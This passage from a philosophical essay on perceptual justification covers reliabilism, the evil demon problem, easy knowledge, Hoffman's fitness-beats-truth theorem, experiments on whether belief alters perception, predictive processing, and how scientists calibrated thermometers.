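In his 1978 paper, BonJour objected that someone like Armstrong's believer is only a useful instrument for other people. If I know that your beliefs about windows match the state of the windows, I can use your belief as evidence, just as I can use a thermometer. But you have no reason to think that your belief is true, and from your own point of view it would be true only by accident. If you noticed that beliefs of this kind kept turning out to be true, you would have a reason, but your belief would then rest on what you had noticed and wouldn't be basic.

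Two years later BonJour illustrated the objection with the case of Norman, a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right but who has no evidence for or against his having this power. One morning he has a hunch that the president is in New York, and believes it. If he thinks he is clairvoyant, he thinks so without reason. If he doesn't, he should wonder how he could know where the president is. Either way, BonJour says, his belief about the president is irrational, even though a reliable process produced it.

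Goldman replied that Norman does have evidence against his power. If he were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed by now that he kept having strange convictions that turned out to be true. Beddor tests this reply by imagining Norman as a baby who sees his mother, hears the dog, and knows by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby hasn't had time to notice whether he has a record of such convictions, and Beddor thinks the baby's belief about his father is justified. I find this fairly persuasive, though some philosophers think the clairvoyant belief is less justified than the other two.

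If Goldman's reply is right, reliability isn't enough, because a reliably formed belief can still have a defeater. Goldman allowed for this in 1979. Suppose Dina sees a red sculpture, and a member of the museum staff wrongly tells her that it is white and lit by red lights. Her eyes are as reliable as before, but she should now doubt that it is red. Goldman's explanation is that she had another reliable process available, believing what the staff tell her, and would have given up her belief if she had used it.

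That explanation counts too many beliefs as unjustified. Beddor's Harry is very good at predicting what the sceptical philosopher Peter Unger would have advised in 1975, and admires him so much that he would follow the advice. If Harry thought about Unger while looking at a tree, he would stop believing in the tree. But he hasn't thought about Unger, and surely his belief isn't unjustified just because he could. Its justification seems to depend on which processes Harry *should* use, and that is hard to explain without using the idea of a good reason, which Goldman had hoped to explain in terms of reliability.

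### The demon's victim

Philosophers have also described the opposite of Norman's case, in which someone seems justified but is unreliable. Renée lives in a world where a demon causes all her experiences. When she seems to pick up her coffee, there is no cup. Her experiences are just like yours, and she reasons from them exactly as you do. If justification depends on reliability in her own world, none of her perceptual beliefs is justified. Most people find that hard to accept. Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem because it uses the demon to challenge a theory of justification, rather than our knowledge as the old problem did.

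One reply is that Renée is only blameless, like a driver who does 61 miles an hour in a 60 zone while his newly broken speedometer shows 59. But the driver has done something he shouldn't have, whereas Renée, like Bob with his hallucinated coffee, is responding as people should to how things look.

Other reliabilists judge the demon's victim by how well perception works in our world, so her beliefs count as justified, as we wanted. But Beddor points out that the demon could apply the same rule from his own world, where perception is unreliable, and truly say that our perceptual beliefs are unjustified.

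A third approach, which Beddor finds in different forms in Burge and others, is to judge a process by how well it works in the conditions it is for. The heart is for pumping blood because pumping blood is why hearts exist today. If Renée grew up in a world like ours and the demon captured her last week, her eyes are still for seeing things around her, and they would work well in normal conditions. If she and all her ancestors have always been in the demon's power, her vision never had that function. Defenders of this approach must then find another way to count her as justified, or accept that she isn't.

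Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which is a true belief that you owe to a reliable ability, from reflective knowledge, for which you also need a coherent understanding of how you know and why you can trust that ability. Norman can have at most animal knowledge of where the president is. Renée's beliefs about her surroundings are false, so she has neither kind of knowledge, but they fit into a picture of herself and the world that is as coherent as yours. This explains why we want to credit Norman for his reliability and Renée for her coherence.

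Given this distinction, a child can know that the window is wet without continuing the regress. Someone who wants reflective knowledge must also understand why eyesight is reliable, and will probably have to use their eyes to find out.

### Checking the senses with the senses

Suppose you see a goldfinch outside the window, and I want to find out whether you are right. I could go and look, but then I would be relying on my own senses. I could set up a camera, but somebody would have to look at the photograph. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines a science of ecology so advanced that we could work out that a goldfinch must have been there, as astronomers worked out the position of Neptune before anyone had seen it. That science would still have to start from observations.

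Arguments from success have the same problem. Trusting our senses lets us predict and control what happens, but we have to look to find out whether a prediction was correct. Alston leaves open that someone might show by pure thought that the senses are reliable, as Descartes tried to do.

He calls this epistemic circularity, and distinguishes it from an argument that has its conclusion among its premises. Suppose you list many perceptual beliefs, note that 97 per cent of them were true, and conclude that the senses are reliable. That conclusion isn't among your premises, but you took it for granted in practice when you decided which beliefs were true.

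Alston argues that you could still become justified in this way. If the way a tree looks is enough to justify your belief that it is there, you can be justified in every item on the list without first being justified in believing that your senses are reliable. The argument can't persuade anyone who distrusts their senses, because they won't accept the items. It can help someone who has always relied on their senses but can't see why they should.

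You can ask for more by insisting on showing that you are justified in believing each item, and then in believing whatever you used to show that. Alston thinks you will soon have to use the reliability of the senses as a premise, which makes the argument circular in the ordinary way. He concludes that we can *be* justified in trusting our senses, but can't have what he calls "full reflective assurance" that we are.

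### Roxanne's petrol gauge

This sounds reasonable until you see how easy such an argument can be. In a case that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, and that Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, discusses, Roxanne believes what the petrol gauge in her car tells her. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about it either way. On Monday she reasons as follows:

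1. The gauge reads "full". (She can see that it does.)
2. The tank is full. (She believes the gauge.)
3. So the gauge was right today.

She does the same every day. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

This is plainly a bad way to check a gauge, but reliabilists have trouble saying what is wrong with it. On their view, Roxanne is justified in the first step because her eyes are reliable, and in the second because the gauge is reliable. The third step follows from the other two, and drawing a general conclusion from a run of cases is often a good way to reason.

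Titelbaum argues that Roxanne is running a "no-lose" investigation, which could support the gauge but never count against it. Suppose that a broken gauge points at random to one of five marks. Roxanne would still have recorded ten readings as correct, because she compares the gauge only with itself. Her record was certain whether or not the gauge worked, so it is no evidence that the gauge works. If she had used a dipstick, the chance of a broken gauge matching it on all ten days would have been about one in ten million (5¹⁰ = 9,765,625).

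A reliabilist might say that Roxanne's method is unreliable because it would approve any gauge, however bad. But if 95 gauges in 100 work properly and everyone checked their gauge in her way, 95 people in 100 would reach a true conclusion, which sounds like a reliable process. To rule the method out, you have to ask what she would have concluded if her gauge had been broken. Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge includes a condition like this, that you know something only if you wouldn't have believed it, using the same method, had it been false. The condition explains what Roxanne did wrong, but it also implies that you don't know that you aren't a demon's victim, because you would believe that you weren't even if you were.

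### Is dogmatism in the same trouble?

Dogmatists can avoid the fuel gauge case. For Pryor, what you learn from a gauge depends on your justification for trusting it, so Roxanne isn't justified in believing that the tank is full. But dogmatists think that how things look can justify your beliefs even if you have no reason to trust your eyes. On their view, you could therefore test your colour vision by looking at ten coloured cards and reasoning that the first looks red, so it is red, so your eyes were right, and so on. Dogmatism is more generous than reliabilism here, since it doesn't even require your colour vision to be reliable.

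Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that any theory faces "the problem of easy knowledge" if it lets a source give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable. In one of his examples, a boy in a furniture shop worries that a table that looks red might be a white one under red lights. His father tells him that it looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. The boy has good reason to be dissatisfied with this answer. But if you must know that your eyes are reliable before you can learn from them, it is hard to see how you could ever start.

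Cohen's solution was to use Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge. We begin with animal knowledge of tables and cards. When we have enough of it, and it is coherent enough, we gain reflective knowledge both of those things and of the reliability of our senses. The father's argument fails because the boy was asking for reflective knowledge. In *Easy knowledge* (2005), Peter Markie offers solutions that keep basic knowledge without dividing knowledge into two kinds.

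*Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) asks why, if a method is legitimate, you shouldn't use it to certify itself. I think the dipstick example suggests an answer. An honest person's word is a good reason to believe most things, but a poor reason to believe that they are honest, because a liar would say the same. Similarly, a source can justify your other beliefs and still be useless as a test of itself. Dogmatists do have to explain why the ten cards add nothing to your reasons for trusting your colour vision. The natural explanation is that the cards would have seemed to confirm it even if it were unreliable. This concerns what makes a good test rather than what justifies a perceptual belief, so dogmatists can accept it and keep their account of how you know that the card is red.

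Unlike Roxanne's check, many ordinary checks on the senses can reveal an error. If you run a finger down a window that looks wet, your finger may come away dry. In the LessWrong discussion *My Skepticism*, a commenter grants that we have to assume our senses are roughly accurate in order to investigate them, but points out that the investigation could still have found otherwise. If we had assumed that they were *perfectly* accurate, we would soon have contradicted ourselves, for example by measuring the Müller-Lyer lines, which look unequal but are the same length. Such checks can expose ordinary faults, but not a demon who makes all the senses agree.

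### Does evolution vouch for the senses?

The argument that our senses must be accurate because our ancestors survived by using them is epistemically circular too, because our reasons for believing in evolution come from the senses. It also depends on the assumption that an animal does better if it sees the world as it is. Natural selection favors animals for how they behave, so a mistaken perception that makes an animal act well helps it as much as an accurate one would.

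In 2021 Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues published a theorem, known as "fitness beats truth", which they take to show that selection works against accurate perception. In their model, an animal has to choose between places to live. The world can be in various states, some more probable than others. Each state gives the animal one of *n* perceptions, with certain probabilities, and each state has a certain payoff in survival and offspring. The payoff needn't increase with the quantity of a resource, since too much salt, for example, is as deadly as too little.

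Two kinds of animal compete. A "truth" animal works out the single most probable state of each place and goes where that state would pay best. A "fitness-only" animal goes where the *average* payoff is highest, given what it perceives. Here is an example of my own, with two pools:

| | More probable state (0.6) | Less probable state (0.4) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
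| Pool B | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |

The truth animal compares 10 with 8, goes to pool A and gets 6 on average, while the fitness-only animal goes to pool B and gets 7.6. According to the theorem, across all possible payoffs and starting probabilities, the chance that fitness-only animals will drive truth animals to extinction is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of perceptions. This minimum is about 78 per cent with ten perceptions and about 98 per cent with a hundred.

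Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue icon helps you open a file, but the file isn't blue, and the icon hides the circuits that do the work. He thinks space, time and physical objects are all part of the desktop.

The mathematics is sound, but the truth animal strangely ignores everything except its best single guess. An animal that correctly perceived a four-in-ten chance that pool A was worthless would have gone to pool B and done exactly as well as the fitness-only animal. The winning strategy also depends on facts about the world, because the average payoffs in the table come from the true probabilities of the pools' states. Hoffman's side can reply that the fitness-only animal needn't represent any of those facts, since selection could simply have given it a liking for the right pools. But then the theorem shows that an animal can do well without representing the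 truth, and that representing one guess about it is worse. It doesn't show that representing the truth fully is a disadvantage.

The theorem also covers every possible set of payoffs, most of which have no pattern. Real payoffs are more orderly, and one perception usually has to serve many purposes. In 2022 Marlene Berke and colleagues gave the example of a stick, which looks the same whether you want to burn it or use it as a weapon. In their evolutionary simulations, the more independent goals a perceptual system had to serve, the closer the best system was to an accurate one.

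Critics have also asked whether Hoffman's argument undermines its own evidence. If fossils and DNA are only icons, it is unclear why we should believe that we evolved. Hoffman replies that the theorem needs only the abstract rules of selection, which could apply to things unlike the animals we seem to see. That is true of the theorem, but to draw a conclusion about us, he needs to know that selection shaped our senses, and people learned that by using those senses.

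Hoffman could reply that his argument assumes the senses are reliable only to show that they are not. Russell once argued in this way that trusting our eyes leads to physics, and that physics then shows that things are not as they look. If trusting the senses led to the conclusion that they give us no information about the world, we would have a reason to stop trusting them. But we would also lose our reason to believe in evolution, which Hoffman's account of why perception misleads us depends on. Russell's conclusion was less drastic, since we can learn from physics that a table is mostly empty space and still trust the instrument readings that showed it.

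## Do our beliefs change what we perceive?

Running a finger down a window that looks wet is a good check because the finger can come away dry. If believing that the window was wet were enough to make it look and feel wet, you would be counting your own belief as evidence for itself. Psychologists have reported influences of belief on perception since the 1940s. How much they matter depends on what the belief influences.

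### Looking, judging, remembering and seeing

A belief or a purpose can change what you attend to. Balcetis and Dunning (2006), in *See What You Want to See*, mention an experiment in which people watched a video of players passing a basketball and counted the passes. Four in ten did not notice a woman in a gorilla suit walk into the middle of the group and beat her chest. Someone who looks only where they expect to be right can get a very one-sided picture. But attention selects from what is there, and anyone who watches the video again can see her.

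A belief can also change what you conclude or say about what you saw. In one experiment, people who held a wide rod across their bodies gave smaller estimates of the gap between two poles, which they made by telling an experimenter how far to pull out a measuring tape. Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, repeated this with a second pair of poles in place of the tape. If the rod made gaps look narrower, it should have narrowed both gaps, and the two errors should have cancelled out. People with the rod still gave smaller estimates, so the rod had changed their answers and not how the gap looked. People once attributed the oddly long figures in El Greco's paintings to an eye defect that stretched everything he saw, but the defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too. Firestone and Scholl name the mistake after him.

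Beliefs and wishes can also affect memory. In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size. Later researchers could reproduce the effect only when people judged the sizes from memory, not while they were looking.

The remaining possibility is that a belief changes the experience itself, so that the window looks different while you are looking straight at it. Looking again more carefully often corrects the other mistakes, but it may not correct this one, because the belief may change the second experience in the same way.

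Firestone and Scholl counted more than 160 papers since 1995 that reported effects on what we see, such as a heavy backpack making hills look steeper. They argue that none of this work shows an effect on experience, because every study makes one of a few mistakes, such as treating a change in judgement as a change in seeing. They accept that vision relies on assumptions of its own, but think these operate whatever the person believes, as they seem to with the Müller-Lyer lines.

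### A letter or a number

Balcetis and Dunning's own experiments tested whether desire affects what people see. In one, 88 students sniffed two drinks, fresh orange juice and a lumpy green "organic veggie smoothie", and learned that a computer would pick the one they had to drink. For some students, a letter on the screen meant juice and a number meant smoothie, while for the others it was the reverse. The screen then showed a shape for 0.4 seconds that could be read as either a B or a 13. The computer seemed to crash, and the experimenter asked whether anything had appeared on the screen.

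Balcetis and Dunning left out 25 students, 15 of them because they had noticed that the shape was ambiguous. Another 13 said that nothing had appeared. Of the 50 who named a figure, 41 named the one that gave them juice. Some may have reported the figure that suited them rather than the one they saw, so later experiments added eye tracking and a word-recognition task. Balcetis and Dunning concluded that people really did see only the figure they reported.

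Even if that is right, the shape fitted both readings, so nobody who saw a B or a 13 was making much of a mistake. Wishes didn't always decide what people reported, either. Nobody who hoped for a letter reported a 13, but of the 32 who hoped for a number and named a figure, 9 reported a B, which meant the smoothie. A wish that decides between two readings the evidence leaves open does far less harm than one that could make someone see a plain 7 as a B.

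### Is a grey banana yellow?

The strongest evidence for an effect on experience concerns the colours of familiar things. In *Memory modulates color appearance*, Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues (2006) showed 14 people photographs of seven fruits and asked them to adjust the colours until each fruit looked grey. People made the banana slightly blue, as if they had to cancel out a yellow that wasn't there. On average they overshot grey by about 8 per cent of the distance between grey and the fruit's usual colour, with averages for individual fruits ranging from 4 to 13 per cent. All 14 people erred in the same direction, and the overshoot was three to five times the smallest difference people can detect. With plain discs and patches of random noise, which have no usual colour, people's settings didn't differ reliably from true grey.

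Hansen and colleagues concluded that memory changes how colours look. Valenti and Firestone (2019) doubted this in *Finding the “odd one out”*. They noted that "grey" covers a range of colours, so people trying to remove all the yellow from a picture of a banana may make it slightly too blue. They also thought the effect was suspiciously large, since a grey picture of a banana plainly looks grey.

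For their own test, they showed people a grey disc, a bluish disc and a bluish banana, and asked which was a different colour from the other two. The blue was the shade that people choose when they try to make a banana grey. If knowing about bananas makes a bluish one look grey, it should match the grey disc, and the bluish disc should stand out. They recruited 220 people online and analysed the 148 who answered consistently. Only 1.4 per cent picked the bluish disc. About 69 per cent picked the grey disc, as you would expect if they saw the colours accurately, and the rest picked the banana, perhaps because its shape was different. In a second experiment, 250 new people also had to remember where the bananas had been, so they couldn't ignore what the objects were. This time, 2.5 per cent picked the bluish disc and 74 per cent picked the grey one.

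This is strong evidence against an effect as large as Hansen and colleagues reported, but not against a small one. If knowledge took away less than half of the banana's blue, the banana would still look more like the bluish disc than the grey one, and people would still pick the grey disc. Three years earlier, in *Memory colours affect colour appearance*, Witzel, Olkkonen and Gegenfurtner (2016) had replied to Firestone and Scholl that none of their pitfalls applied to this work.

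### Bad light and the corner of the eye

Newer experiments have looked for the effect where vision is poor. In *Top-down knowledge can affect perception when the input is ambiguous*, Cohen, Rios and colleagues (2024) showed people grey posters of familiar things in very dim light. Many of the posters seemed to be in colour, but the effect vanished in bright light and never appeared with unfamiliar things.

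Young (2026), in *Does what you know affect what you see?*, describes the published version, which tested 15 students with 16 images. A grey Facebook logo looked blue in dim light and grey in bright light. When the researchers covered most of each poster and told the students what it showed, the students saw no colour. So knowing what a thing is doesn't seem to be enough to make it look coloured. But the students had already seen the same posters in bright light, so they may have expected grey.

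People also see colour poorly away from the centre of their gaze. Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani (2026), in *Enhanced memory colour in peripheral vision*, repeated the fruit experiment with 12 people. They found no effect when people looked straight at the fruit, but a clear one when it was 10 degrees to the side. Their measurements were noisier than earlier ones, so they may have missed a small effect in the centre. In another experiment, 20 people compared a banana they were looking at with one to the side. The one to the side looked greyest when it was about 9 per cent of the way towards blue.

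Plikat, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *Memory color influences conscious object perception*, used a method that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of grey. They showed, for example, a yellow banana to one eye and a blue banana to the other. People in this situation mostly see one picture at a time, and can't easily control when it switches. The 24 participants saw objects in their usual colours for longer. They were also more likely to see the usual colour first when a trial began, although this held reliably only for the yellow and blue pairs. With striped patterns, or objects like mugs that can be any colour, there was no such preference, apart from a general one for red.

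Ten of the participants knew what the study was about, and one of them was an author. Plikat and colleagues also point out that they measured which picture people became conscious of, not whether a grey thing looks yellow. They could not tell whether the cause was the *belief* that bananas are yellow or a habit the visual system had picked up from seeing many yellow bananas. A habit would work much like the assumptions behind the Müller-Lyer illusion, and a person's present opinions would have little effect on it.

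In all these experiments, expectation had the most influence when visual information was poorest. People who want to check something usually get better information by turning on the light and looking straight at it.

### Telling seeing from imagining

We could also mistake what we imagine for what we see. Imagining a pattern of stripes uses some of the same parts of the brain as seeing one. If you couldn't tell which you were doing, looking couldn't serve as a check on your beliefs.

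Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, asked more than 600 people online to imagine stripes while they watched flickering visual noise. For some of them, faint real stripes faded in. Each person had only one critical trial, because people who know that real stripes may appear start looking for them.

People who were deliberately imagining the same stripes that appeared were more likely, not less, to say that they had seen something real, and people with vivid imagery sometimes said so when there was only noise. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that imagined and seen signals add together, and that people take the result for real if it is strong enough.

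With Thomas von Rein and Peter Kok, they then looked for this signal in the brain. For *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), they scanned 26 people who imagined stripes while trying to detect faint real ones, which appeared on half the trials. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain involved in vision, predicted whether people would say the stripes were real, even when there were none. Imagining usually produces weaker activity there than seeing, so judging by its strength normally gives the right answer.

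If we judge whether something is real by the strength of the impression, we will go wrong when the real thing is very faint or the imagined one is unusually vivid. Expectations may also affect how strong an impression seems. Birkbeck, University of London, reports three studies in which over a hundred people learned to expect clearer or fuzzier views of visual patterns. They became more confident when they expected a clear view. But the patterns were stripes at the edge of visibility, which are very different from a window in daylight. Touch offers another check, since imagined rain doesn't wet your finger, but you could be imagining the wetness too.

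### Perception as a corrected guess

A theory called predictive processing connects these results. The light that reaches your eyes could have come from many different scenes. For example, a patch of shading could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a review of research on the edges of vision, describes how people see the shape that fits light from above, where sunlight normally comes from.

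On this theory, the brain carries a model of what is probably out there and uses it to predict the signals from the senses. If it guesses that there is a wet window, it predicts dark streaks and glints, and from those it predicts light and shade at particular points. It then adjusts the guess until the errors, the differences between the signals and the predictions, are small. Errors count for less when the signals are unreliable, as in fog. Your experience is the guess that comes out best.

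Metzger and colleagues use a simple version, in which the colour you see is a weighted average of the colour you expect and the colour your eyes report. If *e* is the variance of the expectation (how widely it spreads around its average) and *s* is the variance of the signal, the weight on the expectation is

*s* / (*e* + *s*).

If your expectation and the sensory signal are equally variable, each gets half the weight. In dim light the signal becomes more variable (*s* goes up), so your expectation gets more weight.

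Hansen and colleagues' result would mean that the expectation has a weight of about 0.08, which would require the signal to be more than eleven times as precise as the expectation. On a scale where the usual banana yellow is 100, grey is 0 and an equally strong blue is −100, a grey banana would then look 8 and a blue one −84. With a weight of 0.5, a grey banana would look 50 and a blue one would look grey. People would then have trouble sorting bananas by eye, though bananas of different colours would still look different from one another. Only at a weight of 1 would every banana look the same yellow and looking tell you nothing about its colour.

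Jakob Hohwy (2016), in *The Self-Evidencing Brain*, draws a bleaker conclusion from the theory. The model's only evidence is the signals at the senses, so everything beyond them, including the person's own body, has to be inferred. Hohwy calls the line between the two an evidentiary boundary and thinks it closes the mind off from everything beyond it. If a brain in a vat received the same signals, its model would succeed just as well.

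This partly repeats an old confusion between what we perceive and the means by which we perceive it. The brain may make its guess from signals, but the guess is about the window. Hohwy can grant this and still say that the same signals might have had another cause. That is true, but it doesn't depend on predictive processing, since eyes respond only to the light that reaches them.

The theory raises a newer problem, because it makes experience depend on expectations, and we can ask what justifies those expectations. Paweł Gładziejewski (2017), in *The Evidence of the Senses*, uses this dependence to answer the Sellarsian dilemma. He accepts BonJour's claim that an experience that presents the world as being a certain way needs justification itself. On his view, an experience results from something like an inference, so it can be well or badly founded, and a well-founded one can support a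 belief.

Expectations seem to need grounds of their own, which would restart the regress. But unlike the premises of an ordinary argument, expectations keep changing when they don't match the signals from the senses. Suppose an expectation starts with the same weight as a single glance. After nine glances with independent errors, it has only a tenth of the total weight. A poor initial expectation therefore matters less and less, provided that it was never held with complete certainty and that the signals carry information about the world.

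Harmen Ghijsen asks in *Predictive Processing and Foundationalism about Perception* (2018) whether perceptual beliefs can still be basic if earlier beliefs help shape them. He looks to externalism for an answer. On a reliabilist view, stored expectations can shape a belief whose justification still comes from how reliably the whole system tracks the world. This keeps the system answerable to the world, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants to be able to tell from the inside that it is.

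### Jill's fear

In Susanna Siegel's best-known example, Jill fears, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, her fear makes his face look angry to her, though he is in an ordinary mood. If dogmatism is right, Jill now seems to have a good reason to believe that he is angry with her.

Siegel thinks Jill's experience gives her little or no new evidence. Suppose Jill tells Jack a rumour, and Jack forgets where he heard it and tells it back to her. She would be silly to count this as a second source. Similarly, her fear has already influenced her experience, so if she adds the experience to her fear as fresh evidence, she counts the fear twice.

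Huemer considers the case from Jill's point of view. Jack looks angry to her, and she has no idea that her fear is responsible. It would be odd for her to conclude that he is calm, or to have no opinion, when he looks furious. Like Pryor, Huemer denies that experiences can be irrational, so he doesn't think the bad origin of Jill's experience stops it from being a reason for belief. If Jill suspects that her fear is making Jack look angry, she has a defeater, and many adults would suspect this.

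This defends Jill well against the charge of being unreasonable, but it defends her evidence less well. If she had started out believing without any grounds that Jack was angry, then by Huemer's principle her belief could have acquired good grounds just by changing how he looked to her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a more familiar case, a football supporter called Dave who sees every tackle on a West Ham player as a foul. Even when a tackle is a foul, according to the encyclopedia, Dave is right only by luck.

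Jack Lyons doesn't think the influence is bad in itself. Suppose someone believes there are snakes about, and this makes her better at spotting them in the grass. Her belief has shaped her experience as much as Jill's fear shaped Jill's, but it has made her perception more reliable. Lyons thinks that whether an influence is harmful depends on how it affects reliability.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. In each row, the chance that Jack is angry, or that there is a snake, is one half before anyone looks.

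| | Looks angry, or like a snake, when it is | Looks that way when it isn't | Chance that it is, if it looks that way | Chance that it is, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill without the fear | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Jill, frightened | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Jill, so frightened that Jack always looks angry | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | – |
| Walker not expecting snakes | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
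| Walker expecting snakes | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

An experience is worthless as evidence if a belief makes something look a certain way just as often when it isn't that way as when it is. In other cases, a belief can weaken the evidence a good deal, as it does for the frightened Jill, or strengthen it, as it does for the walker. The experiments with bananas and posters give no reason to think that people who look straight at something in good light are anywhere near Jill's worst case.

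Jill can still learn a lot when Jack looks calm to her despite her fear, because he is then almost certainly not angry. When he looks angry, she should give the experience less weight, but she may not realize that her fear is strong enough to affect how he looks. She could ask a friend who isn't afraid of Jack how he seems. The friend may misperceive him for other reasons, but not because of Jill's fear.

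## How do scientists test beliefs when every test relies on other beliefs?

When Jill asks a friend whether Jack looks angry, she relies on other beliefs, for example that her friend has good eyes and isn't teasing her. Scientists are in the same position. An astronomer who checks a prediction through a telescope relies on beliefs about lenses, and anyone who checks the lenses relies on beliefs about something else. If people can test beliefs only by using other beliefs, they may learn only whether their beliefs agree with each other, not whether they are true.

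### Otto's table and Kalon's bird

In the early 1930s this problem divided the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who thought all knowledge of the world comes from experience. They called plain records of what an investigator observes "protocol sentences", and one member, Rudolf Carnap, thought these need no verification. Neurath (1932) disagreed in *Protocol Sentences*. He thought a complete protocol would record that at 3:17 Otto wrote down what he had told himself at 3:16 about the table he perceived at 3:15. Otto may have been joking or hallucinating, so other people can reject his record like any other claim.

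Neurath imagines a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand he writes that he perceived only a table in the room, and with his right that he perceived only a bird. Both records are observation reports, but nobody can accept both. Neurath thinks that we compare every new sentence with the sentences we already accept. If they conflict, we can discard the new one or change the others. He pictures a sorting machine with a bell that rings when a new sentence contradicts the rest. The operator must then replace the sentence or rebuild the machine.

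Neurath's image of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea makes the same point. They have no dry dock where they could take the ship apart and start again with the best materials. Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that real shipbuilders can replace a hull plank by plank only in a dock. That may make the ship a poor example, but Neurath's point requires only that people can rely on some beliefs while they replace others.

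Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, replied with an early version of the fairy-tale objection. If truth were only agreement among sentences, a consistent story about a distant star would be as true as a chemistry textbook. He thought people trust a textbook because they know how its statements come about. If every book and teacher agreed but contradicted what he saw, he would keep his own observations and treat everyone else as dreaming.

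Schlick thought that knowledge touches reality in what he called "confirmations", such as "Here now blue". You can understand this sentence only by attending to whatever "here" and "now" point to, and by then you have already seen that it is true. By contrast, the record that M. S. perceived blue on a certain day in April 1934 could be mistaken. Confirmations come at the end of a test, as when an astronomer predicts that a star will lie on the cross wires of a telescope, then looks and sees whether it does.

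Schlick's confirmations are certain and connect belief to the world, but he admitted that nobody can build on them, because each is gone before anyone can draw a conclusion from it. What remains is a memory or a note, which can be wrong. Neurath's machine, by contrast, sorts whatever sentences people feed into it, but he gives no reason to feed in sentences people write after looking rather than ones they make up. BonJour's coherentism later ran into the same problem.

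### Which belief to blame

Quine adopted the image of the ship but insisted that the senses supply the evidence. According to Bergström, in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, Quine distinguished a theory of truth from a theory of evidence. He agreed with Davidson that fitting our experience doesn't make a sentence true, but he thought that reasonable belief does depend on experience, and that without it science would be "solely a quest for internal coherence".

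According to Quine, evidence bears on a theory when the theory implies a generalisation about observable things, such as "Whenever the sun comes out, the snow melts". It almost always takes many theoretical sentences together to imply one. If the sun comes out and the snow doesn't melt, you know that at least one of those sentences is false, but not which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already concluded that scientists can always save a theory by changing another assumption. If the stars aren't where the theory predicts, for example, an astronomer can say that the telescope is faulty.

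When a prediction fails, scientists can choose which belief to change, but later observations may count against their choice. By the 1840s the planet Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. They kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where it had to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Mercury was straying too, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, near the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

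### Two astronomers at dawn

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson questioned whether people with different theories see the same thing. He imagined Tycho Brahe, who thought the Sun goes round the Earth, watching the dawn with Johannes Kepler, who thought the Earth goes round the Sun. Tycho sees the Sun begin its daily journey, while Kepler sees the turning Earth bring it into view. Hanson called observation "theory-laden". In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution in some sense work in different worlds, so they may have no neutral observations to settle their dispute.

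But Tycho and Kepler would have agreed about when the Sun came up and at what point on the horizon. Kepler spent years on a theory of the orbit of Mars, then gave it up because it missed Tycho's measured positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Tycho believed the Earth was stationary, but Kepler could still use his records as evidence against a theory that Kepler himself wanted to keep.

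One of Kuhn's own examples also shows the limits of expectation. Psychologists gave people brief glimpses of playing cards, including a few impossible ones such as a red six of spades. At first people took these for ordinary cards. When they saw the cards for longer, most noticed that something was wrong, though a few never did. In the experiments with bananas and posters, expectation also had the most influence when the view was brief or poor.

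Scientists often don't observe things directly, though. They read instruments, and somebody built those instruments on the basis of a theory.

### Checking thermometers without knowing the temperature

To make a mercury thermometer, you mark the mercury's level in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, and divide the space between into equal parts. This assumes that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. To check that, you would have to compare its expansion with the temperature, which requires a thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature*, Chang (2004) calls this the problem of nomic measurement. You measure something hidden using something visible and a law that connects them, but you can't test the law until you can measure the hidden thing.

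The choice of liquid makes a large difference. Lecture notes on Chang's book from NYU (New York University) include these readings, in degrees Celsius, from thermometers with the same two fixed points:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Scientists could choose a standard thermometer by convention, perhaps whichever makes the laws of heat simplest, instead of trying to find the right one. Henri Victor Regnault, a French physicist working in the 1840s, found a way to test thermometers without deciding in advance what the temperature was. He checked whether thermometers of the same type still agreed when he varied details that shouldn't matter. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made with different glass could disagree by more than 5°C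 at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled with air of different densities disagreed by at most about 0.3°C.

Regnault needed to assume only that a thing has one temperature at a time. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath read 300 and 305, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the true temperature is. Ordinary glass also expands when heated, about a seventh as much as mercury, so changing the glass noticeably changes the reading. Glass expands less than a hundredth as much as air, so changing it affects an air thermometer much less.

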